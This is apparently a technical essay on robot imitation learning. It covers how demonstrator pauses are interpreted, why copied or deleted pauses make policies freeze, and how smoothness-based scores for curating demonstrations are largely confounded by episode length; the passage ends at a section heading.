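A robot should also ignore stillness when the person couldn't have been moving the task forward. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* does this by counting near-stillness as hesitation only during collaboration on an unfinished operation.

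For a robot demonstration, the conditions could be that the controls are engaged, the robot has finished responding to the last command, and the mug isn't yet on the shelf. Suppose a recording contains 12 seconds of stillness. If the person spent 5 seconds repositioning their hand with the controls disengaged, 3 waiting for the gripper to close, and 2 standing still after the mug was on the shelf, only 2 seconds remain to explain.

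The total time needs the same treatment. The framework divides hesitation time by all the collaboration time, including any after the operation is complete. Three seconds of hesitation in a 20-second operation gives a score of 0.15, but the score falls to 0.10 if the collaboration period continues for 10 seconds after the operation is complete.

The evidence that these scores reflect mental effort is limited. Ten people assembled a gearbox with a robot at three levels of difficulty. The overall workload score, which combines hesitation with four other measures, was significantly related to heart measurements in seven of the nine people with complete data. The researchers didn't report the direction or strength of these relationships. For hesitation itself, they show one example in which skin and muscle activity changed during the detected pauses, but also at other times. They call their output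 a behavioural proxy rather than a direct measure of workload.

### An "unexplained" option

Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the listed causes add up to one even when none of them fits, so the robot cannot tell from these probabilities alone that every explanation is poor. Suppose a demonstrator stops for 20 seconds because the phone rings, and the chance of such a long pause is 0.001 under precision or the device and 0.002 under goal doubt or weak preference. With the original starting probabilities, the robot would get 0.31 for precision, 0.31 for goal doubt, 0.15 for weak preference and 0.23 for the device.

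Adding an "unexplained" option solves this problem. If the option starts with a probability of 0.05, taken proportionally from the other four, and a 20-second pause has a 0.1 chance of occurring under it, its probability rises to 0.80 after such a pause.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar safeguard in a robot that helps people steer its arm. The robot has a list of possible goals and estimates a separate β for each. A high β means the person's movements are close to the best way of reaching that goal. If β is low for every goal, the robot infers that the right one is missing from its list, leaves the person in control, and asks for demonstrations of the new task.

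In one test, the arm moved towards a goal that wasn't on the list. The probability of one listed goal quickly rose to almost 1 because it fitted better than the other, but β stayed low for both. Zurek and colleagues therefore use β to decide how much the robot should help. If β is 4, the person's commands get a quarter of the control, and if β is 1 or less, they get all of it.

Eleven people tried the method by controlling a simulated arm with a keyboard. On tasks missing from the robot's list, they made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with an older method that kept steering them towards a listed goal.

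A low β can have other causes. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very erratic operator pursuing a listed goal may appear to be doing something new. A person who stops to think might also seem to be pursuing an unlisted goal. One of their example costs adds up the arm's distance from the goal at every time step, so stopping halfway lowers β for every goal the arm hasn't reached.

### When to ask

A robot doesn't need to identify the cause of a pause if every likely cause calls for the same action. Suppose it has to decide whether to copy the demonstrator's choice of the upper shelf. Copying is fine if the pause came from the need for precision, the device or a weak preference. If it came from doubt about the goal, the choice may have been a guess, and as in the earlier example of the guest, guessing loses 5 on average compared with finding out.

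The expected loss from copying is therefore 5 times the probability of goal doubt. In the worked example, this loss is 1.0 at the start, 1.2 after the pause and 2.5 once the robot accounts for where the pause occurred. If the loss from asking is 2, including the time needed to find out where mugs belong, the robot should ask only after it accounts for the pause's location.

Other decisions depend on different causes of slow movement. Whether the robot should move faster than the demonstrator did depends on whether the task needed precision or the controls were slow. The robot could ask, "Did you need to go slowly there?"

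The person's answer is also only evidence. Suppose the robot asks whether it matters which shelf it uses, and the person says "either's fine". If 90% of people with a weak preference would say this, and 30% of people who doubt the goal would say it out of politeness, the odds of goal doubt to weak preference fall from 2:1 to 2:3. Goal doubt is still likely enough that the robot might also ask whether the person knows where mugs usually go.

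## What happens when pauses are copied or deleted

Imitation learning has no step for working out why a demonstrator paused. If researchers leave the pause in the recording, the policy learns to copy it, which can make the robot freeze. Deleting the pause before training removes any evidence of doubt, and sometimes a wait that the task needs.

### Why a policy gets stuck

Suppose a policy chooses each action from the current camera images and joint positions, with no memory of earlier ones. A demonstrator holds the mug in one spot for 49 frames and moves on in the fiftieth. All 50 frames look the same, but the recorded action is "stay" in 49 of them and "move" in one. What the robot does there depends on how the policy turns these examples into an action. At 50 frames per second and the usual 15 centimetres per second, the possibilities include:

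| How the policy chooses | What the robot does at that spot |
|---|---|
| Takes the most common action | Stays for ever |
| Minimises the average absolute error, which gives the median action | Stays for ever |
| Minimises the average squared error, which gives the mean action | Creeps forward at 0.3 centimetres per second, or stays put if friction holds the joints |
| Picks one of the 50 examples at random each time | Leaves after 1 second on average, but is still there after 3 seconds in about 5% of runs |

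When the robot stays still, the scene doesn't change, so the policy gets the same input again. In the first two rows, it also repeats the same action. The demonstrator moved on because of a mental change that the cameras didn't record, perhaps remembering which shelf to use.

Demonstrators who don't pause have little influence at that spot, because each contributes only about one frame there. Another 48 people would have to carry the mug straight through before "move" was as common as "stay".

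*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, one action at a time. Its developers removed near-zero actions from a set of simulated demonstrations because such models otherwise copied those actions and froze indefinitely at certain points.

### Predicting further ahead

In 2023, ACT and diffusion policy partly addressed the problem of pauses by predicting a sequence of actions at once. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), which introduced ACT, explains that a policy that predicts single actions struggles with a pause because the right action depends on the time as well as the scene. Predicting a sequence can help if the pause fits inside it.

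In the 50-frame example, a policy that predicts 20 actions at a time can still get stuck, because from 30 of the 50 frames, the next 20 recorded actions are all "stay". The robot may carry out 20 of these, look again, and find the same scene. If the policy predicts 50 actions, the sequence from every frame includes the departure, and the examples differ only in when the robot leaves.

Longer sequences make the robot slower to react, because it carries out more actions before it looks again. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Diffusion Policy* that carrying out eight actions at a time worked best for most of their tasks.

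Giving the policy memory might also help, because it could use how long it has been still to learn when to move. But it can also learn to repeat its last action. In the 49-frame pause, "stay" follows "stay" 48 times, so repeating the last action is almost always correct.

Chi and colleagues compared their method, diffusion policy, with LSTM-GMM, a policy that has a memory. The robot had to hold a ladle still in thick tomato sauce until the ladle filled, then pour the sauce onto pizza dough. LSTM-GMM failed to lift the ladle after scooping in 15 of 20 attempts. The researchers suspect that its memory was too short to distinguish filling the ladle from lifting it. Diffusion policy succeeded in 79% of attempts, but the two policies differ in more than how they handle pauses.

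### Arms that never started

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested the effect of removing stillness from the start of the same recordings. One operator used a second arm to teach a low-cost robot arm to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red balls. The recordings began a median of 2.8 seconds before the operator moved, and this idle time made up 17.4% of all frames.

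Cowling trained four types of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and gave the robot 30 seconds for each attempt. SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models that other researchers had already trained on data from many robots. These are the results for starting:

| Policy | Lead-in | Sequence predicted | Attempts in which the arm never started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | Kept | 1.6 s | 106 of 110 |
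| Diffusion policy | Removed | 1.6 s | 15 of 150 |
| SmolVLA | Kept | 1.7 s | 94 of 200 |
| ACT | Kept | 3.3 s | 0 of 300 |
| π0.5 | Kept | 1.7 s | 0 of 310 |

Removing the lead-in also raised diffusion policy's successes from 3 of 110 attempts to 49 of 150. Cowling tested the two versions on different days, but a newly trained policy that kept the lead-in, tested alongside the trimmed ones, still failed to start in 9 of 10 attempts. However, two other retrained policies that kept the lead-in failed to start in only 8 of 20 attempts. Brighter light, closer to the recording conditions, also helped some of the frozen policies start.

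The length of the predicted sequence explains part of the pattern. Unlike diffusion policy and SmolVLA, ACT predicted further ahead than the typical lead-in, so most of its examples from the starting position included the first movement. But π0.5 always started even though it predicted no further ahead than SmolVLA, and Cowling does not explain why.

Counting frames doesn't fully explain the diffusion policy result either. The robot carried out 24 actions before predicting again, and a 2.8-second lead-in has 84 frames. If the policy had picked among these frames at random, each prediction would have had more than a one-in-four chance of starting the movement, and the robot would almost certainly have moved within 30 seconds. The policy may have learned small differences between early and late frames, so that an arm at rest resembled the early ones.

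*Spa-Bench* (2026), a set of tests of how robots follow spatial instructions, reports the same trouble with a similar arm. The team removed 42,333 idle frames from the starts of 1,176 demonstrations, an average of 36 each. One policy was trained on demonstrations that kept their idle starts, and it often stayed at the starting position. The team therefore moved the arm up slightly before each scored run, and later estimated the change at about a centimetre.

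### What filters remove

Some filters delete still frames anywhere in a recording. The one in *SCAP* (2026) removes a frame if, before the next frame, every joint turns by less than 0.0001 radians and the gripper's width changes by less than a tenth of a millimetre. At 30 frames per second, the joint threshold is about 0.17 degrees per second. The filter has no minimum pause length, so it deletes even a single still frame.

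If the arm with the mug held perfectly still during its 1.5-second pause, this filter would turn the halting run into the quick run. *SCAP* keeps the original timestamps, so someone could still find the pause, but the 32 future positions its policy predicts no longer cover a fixed amount of time.

*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) skipped frames in which the player did nothing. When the player repeated an action, the researchers kept one copy with the number of frames it had lasted, and the program had to learn that number too. A pause could be stored the same way, as one frame marked "stay, 75 frames", which would preserve its length without filling the training data with copies.

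Filtering can also leave a policy with no examples of when to keep still. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. The robot moved in every attempt, and with five of the policies it completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of attempts. Jang and colleagues point out that each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is done, and that some researchers also delete the still frames in between. They didn't test how much the deletion contributes to the unprompted movement.

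Keeping the still frames might not have solved this, because a pause mid-task isn't an example of waiting for an instruction. The researchers therefore trained one policy with explicit examples of waiting, replacing 15% of its instructions with blanks, nonsense or vague requests and making "hold still" the correct action. The policy stopped completing tasks when given such inputs, but only one of three training runs kept the arm reliably in place. It still started moving when the instruction was impossible to carry out.

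### Using the stillness as a cue

Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, studied robots that stop mid-task. They used nine simulated two-armed tasks, such as putting fruit in a bowl or a glass on a rack, with 214 to 616 human demonstrations of each. The demonstrations often contained short pauses before difficult movements.

When the researchers trained their main policy on unfiltered demonstrations, 84.9% of its failed attempts included idling, meaning that the joints barely moved for longer than a set time. They trained it by minimising absolute error, which favours staying still wherever most of the matching frames show no movement.

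They then deleted small actions from the training data and had the robot carry out 40 actions at a time instead of 20. The share of failures that involved idling fell to 3.5%, but overall success often fell too, even after extensive tuning. Chen and colleagues suggest that small actions often belong to the parts of a task that need precision. The longer sequences may also have reduced success by making the robot slower to react, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

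When the robot froze, its policy was predicting the same ineffective action again and again, although a frozen robot might look undecided between several. The policy's predictions varied about a sixth as much when the robot was idling as when it was moving. A program such as DemoSpeedup, which speeds up the parts of a task where predictions vary, would probably have classified these moments as precise.

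Instead of deleting the pauses, Chen and colleagues used idling to decide when the robot should try something else. Their method, Pause-Induced Perturbations, watches for idling while the robot works and then moves the arms part of the way back towards their starting position:

new target = σ × current position + (1 − σ) × starting position

The simulated tasks used a σ of 0.6, so if a joint started at 0 degrees and got stuck at 50, its new target would be 30 degrees. The policy then resumes from a slightly different position, where it may predict a more useful action.

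This raised the average success rate by 4.4 percentage points with no further training. The gain was almost 10 points for the fruit bowl and smaller for inserting parts, where the objects often ended up in positions unlike any in the demonstrations. When a real robot hand had to plug in a connector, success rose by 15 to 35 points, depending on the connector, but each method got only 20 attempts.

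The modest gain in simulation suggests that idling was only part of the problem in many of the 84.9% of failures. For example, a robot may stop moving after it has dropped the glass out of reach, and nudging its arms won't help it recover the glass.

Chen and colleagues also trained the policy on the nudged attempts, making the actions in successful attempts more likely and those that led to idling in failed attempts less likely. After 5,000 earlier attempts per task, another 250 ordinary attempts barely improved the policy, but 250 nudged attempts did improve it.

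The real robot idled for a different reason than the simulated robots did. A program, rather than people, generated its training data, which contained no pauses. The researchers attribute its stops to differences between simulation and reality, and to details that its cameras and sensors couldn't distinguish. So a robot that stops isn't necessarily copying a human pause, let alone one caused by doubt.

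### Lead-ins, waits and doubts

Whether to delete stillness depends on where it falls and what the person was doing. Cowling's operator always had to pick up the green ball, so the operator was probably doing little more than getting ready during the lead-in. But if a recording starts with the prompt "put the mug away", its lead-in is the response time, which can be evidence of a close choice. A researcher who trims such a recording should save the length of the lead-in first.

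Pauses later in the task need more care:

| Reason for the stillness | If the policy copies it | If a filter deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting ready before the first movement | The robot may never start | The robot usually loses nothing |
| Waiting for a ladle to fill | The robot waits, but may not notice when the ladle is full | The robot lifts the ladle too early |
| Checking a shelf's brackets | The robot stops without checking anything | The robot doesn't stop to check |
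| Choosing between two shelves | The robot stops, then uses the shelf from the demonstration | The person's choice looks certain |
| Waiting for a delayed picture | The robot waits even if it has no delay | The robot usually loses nothing |

When the controls cause the pauses, the best solution is to fix the controls. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) traces many pauses and corrections to lag, limited reach and controls that make people switch between modes. It recommends removing these causes before collecting more data.

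Pauses for checking are different because the robot needs the information that the person stopped to get. The Maniformer team found that policies chose the correct arm half the time, no better than chance, when the recordings lacked the visual information behind the choice. Accuracy rose to 100% after demonstrators included an active search in their recordings. With the mug, the demonstrator could point the robot's camera at the brackets before moving on, so that the policy could learn to respond to what the camera shows as well as copy the pause.

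### Keeping a pause as a label

Nothing like that is visible when a person chooses a shelf, because the deciding happens in their head. A researcher could still remove the stop from the movement training data and store it separately as a label. The label would need to include the place and length of the stop, the camera images at that moment, and whether the controls were engaged and up to date. It should also record the likely causes as probabilities, like those in the earlier worked example.

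A researcher would have to check those probabilities against evidence other than the pause, for instance by asking some demonstrators right after a run why they paused. The researcher would also need to keep the runs without a pause, to know how often demonstrators paused at that point.

A second program could then learn from the labels when to ask a question, while the policy learned only how to move. Suppose 10 of 50 demonstrators stopped at the fork, and 8 of those 10 said afterwards that they hadn't known which shelf to use. The robot would have a reason to ask about the shelf before it got there, and could carry the mug past the fork without stopping.

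## Estimating a demonstrator's skill from fluent movement

Researchers can change how much a policy learns from a recording instead of deleting the pauses in it. This is one form of curation, in which researchers score demonstrations and then keep or weight them by score. Several scores reward fluency, on the theory that skilled people move smoothly.

### Weighted imitation

In ordinary imitation learning, the training program adds up the policy's errors over every step of every demonstration. Weighted imitation multiplies each demonstration's errors by a weight first:

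total loss = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ error(i, t)

The subscript i indexes the demonstration, t indexes the step within it, and wᵢ is the demonstration's weight. Filtering is the case where every weight is 0 or 1.

A weight could track any of three things:

- Skill: how well the person usually does the task with these controls.
- Confidence in the moment: how sure they are of the decision they are making now.
- Success: whether this run reached the goal.

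Suppose two operators each use a robot arm to put a mug on a shelf, and both succeed. The experienced one may stop where the paths to different shelves split because nobody has told them which shelf to use, while the beginner may be certain about the shelf but need three tries to grasp the mug. Giving a demonstration less weight whenever the arm stops would reduce the experienced operator's influence for a reason unrelated to skill.

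### Operators graded by experience

Much of the research on curation uses a collection called robomimic. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, had six people control simulated robot arms with their smartphones. They graded two experienced operators as "better", two adequate ones as "okay" and two inexperienced ones as "worse". Each person gave 50 demonstrations of each of the three tasks below. These are the average lengths in time steps:

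| Task | Better | Okay | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 72 | 94 | 145 |
| Moving a can to a bin | 143 | 181 | 304 |
| Fitting a square nut on a rod | 185 | 265 | 357 |

According to the robomimic documentation, all these demonstrations succeeded, so success can't explain the differences in length between grades. But with only two people in each grade, some of the difference could come from how fast each person habitually moves. Lengths also varied a lot within a grade, with a standard deviation of 148 steps among the worse operators on the can task.

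Mandlekar and colleagues call length a proxy for quality, but ordinary training gives longer demonstrations more influence. In the can task, an average demonstration has 143 steps from a better operator and 304 from a worse one, so the worse operator supplies 68% of the pair's steps. With equal numbers of demonstrations from all three grades of operator, the worse operators supply 48% of the steps and the better ones 23%. To give the two average demonstrations equal influence, a researcher would have to multiply the longer one's errors by 143/304, or 0.47.

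The slower data harms some policies but not others. On the nut task, a policy without memory succeeded 58.7% of the time when it learned only from the better operators, and 46.7% after Mandlekar and colleagues added the worse operators' demonstrations. The same addition improved a policy with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. Adding the okay operators' demonstrations instead gave 74.0%, so for this policy the lowest-graded demonstrations were almost as useful as the middle ones.

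### Jerk and spectral arc length

The oldest measure of smoothness is jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. Researchers often square it and add it up over the movement:

J = ∫ |d³x/dt³|² dt

A smoother movement has a lower J, but so does a slower one. If someone follows the same path with the same pattern of speeding up and slowing down but takes twice as long, the jerk at each point falls by a factor of 8 and J by a factor of 32. A beginner who moved slowly and evenly would get an excellent score. The jolt when a gripper touches an object also raises J.

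Spectral arc length avoids some of these problems. It starts with the hand's speed over time and breaks it down into waves of different frequencies, as an audio program does with sound. Slow changes in speed appear at low frequencies and tremor at high ones. The program then plots the logarithm of each wave's strength against its frequency and measures the length of the resulting curve:

SAL = −Σₖ √((fₖ − fₖ₋₁)² + (Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁)²)

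Here fₖ is the k-th frequency and Lₖ is the logarithm of the strength at that frequency. The minus sign makes scores closer to zero better. This example uses only four frequencies:

| Curve | L at 0 Hz | L at 1 Hz | L at 2 Hz | L at 3 Hz | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls smoothly | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4.65 |
| Has a bump | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −5.89 |
| Stays flat | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3.00 |

The bump makes the curve longer and the score worse. A stop mid-movement tends to have this effect, because it splits the speed record into two humps whose waves reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel at others. But the flat curve scores best, even though it comes from a single instantaneous burst of speed. The formula therefore measures how uneven the curve is, which is only a rough guide to the amount of tremor.

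The length of the recording also affects this score. A recording of 143 steps gives 71 terms in the sum, and one of 304 steps gives 152. If both curves are equally jagged from one frequency to the next, the longer recording's curve could be about twice as long.

### Distance from a smoothed path

*Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) combines spectral arc length with a new score, the Trajectory-Envelope Distance (TED), in a system called RINSE.

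To calculate TED, the program cuts the recording wherever the gripper makes or breaks contact, so that it doesn't penalise the sudden changes that contact causes. It fits a simple smooth curve to each piece, then matches each recorded point with a nearby point on the smooth version, allowing the two to run at different speeds. TED is the average distance between matched points:

TED = (1/|P|) Σ √(distance² + (0.25 × angle)²)

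The sum runs over all |P| matched pairs, and the angle is the difference in the gripper's orientation. A lower TED means a smoother path.

The two scores respond differently to the stop in the mug demonstration. If the mug travels in a straight line, the smooth curve lies on the same line and the matching step compensates for the delay, so TED is close to zero for both the quick and halting runs. It would rise if the person wavered from side to side. Spectral arc length uses only speed, so it can detect the stop but not the direction of the hand's movement.

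### Why smoother data might help

Kulkarni and colleagues base their case on the errors that no policy can avoid. Suppose a policy predicts one action for each situation, and training penalises the square of its error. The expected loss has two parts:

expected loss = (distance from the average action)² + spread of the recorded actions

Training can shrink the first part but not the second, which Kulkarni and colleagues call the noise floor. If a fraction α of the data comes from clean demonstrations with spread σ_c², and the rest from noisy ones with spread σ_n², and both kinds have the same average action, the floor is

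σ² = α σ_c² + (1 − α) σ_n²

If half the data is of each kind, with spreads of 1 and 9, the floor is their average, 5. Dropping the noisy half lowers it to 1, but halving the data roughly doubles the error from having too few examples. If that error was 2, the total falls from 7 to 5. If it was 5, the total rises from 10 to 11, so filtering does harm.

The argument assumes that demonstrators who move smoothly agree on what to do. If half of them carry the mug fluently to one shelf and half to the other, filtering for smoothness can't reduce the spread where their paths split. Kulkarni and colleagues also treat hesitation, tremor and faults in the controls as the same kind of noise, so a pause to check a bracket would count against the demonstration just as a shaky hand would.

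### What RINSE achieved

Kulkarni and colleagues trained diffusion policies on the smoothest demonstrations and on the full collections. These are the success rates, with the first three tasks in simulation and the last two on a real robot:

| Task | Kept | Spectral arc length | TED | Random subset | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a hammer between two arms | 50 of 300 | 55% | 46% | – | 39% |
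| Assembling a frame and hanging a tool | 100 of 200 | 71% | 58% | – | 63% |
| Fitting a square nut | 50 of 300 | 72% | 75% | – | 76% |
| Pushing a block | 100 of 200 | 84% | 88% | 59% | 68% |
| Picking and placing | 40 of 80 | 68% | 76% | 55% | 76% |

The comparison with random subsets shows that the ranking matters as well as the number of demonstrations. However, each real-robot policy had only 25 attempts, so 88% against 68% is 22 successes against 17. Which score works better also varies by task, and on the hanging task, filtering with TED did worse than not filtering.

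The weights can also vary continuously. In another test, Kulkarni and colleagues weighted each demonstration by exp(−λq), where q is its roughness rank, from 0 for the smoothest to 1 for the roughest. They set λ to 2.876, which gives the smoothest demonstration about 18 times the weight of the roughest. They then added these weights to Re-Mix, a method for setting how heavily to sample each of several datasets, and the resulting mixture was much the same as before. They take this as evidence that smoothness reflects the quality of a dataset, but the evidence is weak because the weights only changed the balance within each dataset, and Re-Mix still compared the datasets by its usual method.

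Other results suggest that the scores don't measure skill alone. Demonstrations were smoothest when people guided the arm, rougher when they used virtual-reality controllers, and roughest when they used a 3D mouse, a knob that the user pushes and twists. TED was up to four times as large with the mouse. Demonstrations that operators described as easier also had better spectral scores. A competent person using a 3D mouse for a difficult task could therefore look unskilled.

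Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth demonstration can still be poor, so they assume someone has already removed the failures. They also warn that TED may penalise abrupt movements that a task requires.

### Total spectral power

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, propose a simpler score. It breaks down the hand's position, rather than its speed, into waves along each of the three axes, and adds up their power:

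W = Σ_Ω Σ_d |X_d(Ω)|²

Here Ω is the frequency, d is the axis, and X_d(Ω) is the size of the wave at that frequency. A higher W is supposed to mean a worse demonstration. Sojib and colleagues reason that beginners oscillate, correct abruptly and pause for long periods, and that their sudden movements add power at high frequencies.

But the formula gives every frequency the same importance. A standard result, Parseval's theorem, says that the total power then equals

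W = T Σₜ |xₜ|²

where T is the number of steps and xₜ is the hand's position at step t. This is T² times the average squared distance from the origin of the coordinates. Shuffling the positions into a random order would make the movement wildly erratic and leave W unchanged. Doubling the number of steps at the same average squared distance would quadruple it. For the can, the difference in length alone would give a worse operator's average demonstration about 4.5 times the W of a better operator's.

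If the researchers' program follows the printed formula, W is therefore largely a measure of duration. It could still be useful, since length tracks the robomimic grades. Sojib and colleagues found that W did better than jerk and the distance the hand travelled, but they didn't compare it with the number of steps.

They tested W on robomimic and on Layman2, which contains 15 non-experts' demonstrations of the can and nut tasks. With grades numbered from 1 to 3, the half of the robomimic can data with the lowest W had an average grade of 2.53, compared with about 2 for a random half and 2.67 for the best possible half. Ranking the demonstrations by W took 10 seconds, while two methods that train models to evaluate the data took five or six hours.

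Across eight comparisons, removing half the data based on W raised the average success rate from 58% to 74%. Removing the lowest-graded half gave 72%. The largest gain was for the can in Layman2, from 31% to 86%. The success rate of a policy that used camera images fell from 87% to 85% for the nut in robomimic.

The researchers also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a robot to open a microwave. For each person, they trained one version of π0.5 on all 15 to 20 demonstrations and another without the 40% that had the highest W. Removing those demonstrations raised average success in 20 attempts from 15% to 38%. For one participant, success rose only from 10% to 15%, while DemInf, one of the slower ranking methods, raised it to 35%.

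This test compared each person's demonstrations with one another, so habitual slowness didn't count against anyone. But the participants used both a 3D mouse and a virtual-reality controller, and the filter may have favoured demonstrations from one device. Sojib and colleagues concede that W can favour a smooth failure and doesn't capture every aspect of a good demonstration. They recommend W for tasks where the movement itself is the main difficulty.

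### Learning whom to trust

Other methods estimate quality without starting from smoothness. In an early example, *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021; a different Zhang from the Sokoban study) weight each step rather than whole demonstrations. They call this weight confidence, meaning how likely the step is to belong to a good policy, not how sure the demonstrator felt.

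The program imitates the weighted data, checks whether the result ranks a few demonstrations in the right order, and adjusts the weights to improve the ranking. Someone has to supply the correct order for about 5% of the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues preferred this to asking people to score demonstrations, because a cautious person might score the same performance lower than an optimistic one would. They tested the method on hand-crafted demonstrations and on demonstrations from partly trained programs, so the results provide little evidence about human pauses.

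Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, need no rankings, only a record of who gave each demonstration. Their method learns the policy and each person's skill together. When there are n possible actions, it assumes

P(action) = ρ π*(action) + (1 − ρ)/n

Here π* is the ideal policy and ρ is the person's skill, from 0 for random actions to 1 for ideal ones. If the best of four directions is forward, someone with a ρ of 0.6 moves forward with probability 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7. The program searches for the policy and skill levels that make the recorded actions most probable. People whose actions fit the shared policy get a high ρ, and the policy then learns more from them.

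Estimating skill this way can confuse disagreement with lack of skill. Suppose eight people put a mug on the upper shelf and two put it on the lower. If everyone is skilled and the ideal policy uses the upper shelf 80% of the time, the probability of these choices is 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or 0.0067. If the ideal policy always uses the upper shelf and the two who used the lower shelf chose at random, the probability is 0.5², or 0.25. The choices are 37 times more likely under the second explanation, even if those two people knew what they wanted. Slowness can also be confused with lack of skill, because a small movement is a different action from a large one.

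The skill estimates can be informative when a task has clear standards. Beliaev and colleagues sorted chess players into five groups by rating, and the method ranked the groups correctly from their endgame moves, although the top two were almost tied.

The evidence for robots is less clear. On the robomimic nut task, the method's average success rate was 66.4%, compared with 61.6% for a policy with memory that treated all demonstrators alike. The gain was 7 to 8 percentage points when the data came from one grade of operator, 3 to 4 with two grades, and zero with all three. If the benefit came from distinguishing skilled operators from unskilled ones, it should have been largest with all three. Adding grades also added data, so the method may mainly help when data is scarce.

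Beliaev and colleagues' method can also let ρ vary with the situation, so that it can represent someone who is good at grasping and poor at placing. They tested such uneven skills only in a simulation with three separate skills and one expert in each. When the experts acted almost randomly outside their own skill, the learned policy scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. In their other experiments, letting ρ vary did not improve performance.

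### Counting the steps to success

A more recent method penalises slowness without measuring smoothness. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The training method gives a reward of −1 for every step until the task is done, and a large penalty for failure. A second model learns to predict the total reward still to come, so in a run that will succeed, it predicts minus the number of steps left.

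The method then calculates the advantage of what the robot did over the next N steps:

advantage = rewards over N steps + prediction afterwards − prediction before

Suppose the mug is 100 steps from the shelf and there are 50 steps per second. After a second of ordinary progress, the advantage is −50 + (−50) − (−100) = 0. After a second of standing still, it is −50 + (−100) − (−100) = −50. A pause that achieves nothing therefore has a negative advantage, whatever caused it.

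Amin and colleagues argue that weighting actions by their advantage amounts to filtering, because it discards or nearly ignores much of the data. They instead keep all the data and label each action as having a positive or negative advantage. The policy learns from both kinds of action and is given the positive label when it runs. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, the full method more than doubled the number of successes per hour. It also trained on the robot's own attempts and on human corrections, so the gain can't be due to the scoring alone.

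The researchers don't apply this test to all human movements. When they start training on a new task, they label all of its demonstrations positive, which they found worked slightly better. They always label human corrections positive, however slowly the person made them.

A useful pause can also get a positive score. Suppose a failed run counts as −1,000 and the shelf has a 10% chance of collapsing. The prediction before the stop is 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −190. If a 75-step check shows that the brackets are sound, the prediction becomes −100, and the advantage is −75 + (−100) − (−190) = +15. The score is positive only if the cameras show what the check revealed. If the person pressed on the shelf and felt that it was firm, the images might look the same as before, in which case the check would score −75.

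## Whether selecting fluent demonstrations improves a robot

A score can identify bad demonstrations without leading to a better robot, so researchers need two tests. In a detection test, they check whether the score ranks good demonstrations above bad ones. In a training test, they train one policy on the demonstrations the score selects and another on a random selection of the same size, then compare how often the robot succeeds with each.

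Researchers usually measure detection by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random good demonstration gets a better score than a random bad one. An AUROC well below 0.5 is worse than guessing, because selecting the demonstrations with the best scores will tend to keep the bad ones.

### Smoothness and episode length

In *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, Bassi (2026) tested the two scores in RINSE, spectral arc length and TED. Spectral arc length depends on the frequencies in the hand's speed, and TED is the distance between the recorded path and a smoothed copy. Bassi first checked whether the scores could separate the 100 demonstrations of robomimic's can task by better operators from the 100 by worse ones. Spectral arc length separated them very well, with an AUROC of 0.952, but ranking the demonstrations from shortest to longest gave 0.957.

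Spectral arc length has more terms for longer recordings, and its correlation with recording length was 0.97. When Bassi divided each score by the recording's length, the AUROC fell to 0.582.

Bassi also compared demonstrations of similar length:

| Length in steps | Demonstrations | Length alone | Spectral arc length | TED | Mean jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 200 | 0.957 | 0.952 | 0.558 | 0.584 |
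| 120–220 | 98 | 0.801 | 0.793 | 0.653 | 0.862 |
| 130–190 | 74 | 0.753 | 0.759 | 0.631 | 0.906 |
| 140–175 | 40 | 0.485 | 0.628 | 0.359 | 0.896 |

As length became less informative, spectral arc length also became less informative, while jerk became more so. This is probably because the worse operators usually moved more slowly, which lowers jerk and can hide a lot of unsteadiness. Comparing demonstrations of equal length removes the advantage of moving slowly.

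The last row contains only seven demonstrations by worse operators, so moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top could change an AUROC by 1/7, or 0.14. The 95% confidence interval for spectral arc length runs from 0.378 to 0.856. The trend across all four rows is better evidence than any single row.

The nut task showed the same trend. The AUROC for separating operators by spectral arc length fell from 0.898 on all 200 demonstrations to 0.480 on the 30 that lasted 200 to 240 steps, while the AUROC for jerk rose from 0.431 to 0.896. But the distance the hand travelled also separated the operators in those 30, with an AUROC of 0.887. The worse operators covered more distance in about the same time, so they must have moved faster on average, and that alone would raise their jerk.

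Rehabilitation researchers knew about this problem long before RINSE. Balasubramanian, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues (2015), in *On the analysis of movement smoothness*, argue that a valid measure of smoothness must not depend on duration, and they concede that their original measure, spectral arc length, did. Their revised version, SPARC, leaves out frequencies above the point where the movement's signal becomes very weak. *Comparison of Various Smoothness Metrics for Upper Limb Movements* found no correlation between SPARC and duration when healthy people reached for targets. RINSE includes every frequency, and Bassi didn't test SPARC, so the audit doesn't rule out a fluency score that is independent of length.

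### Why hovering looks smooth

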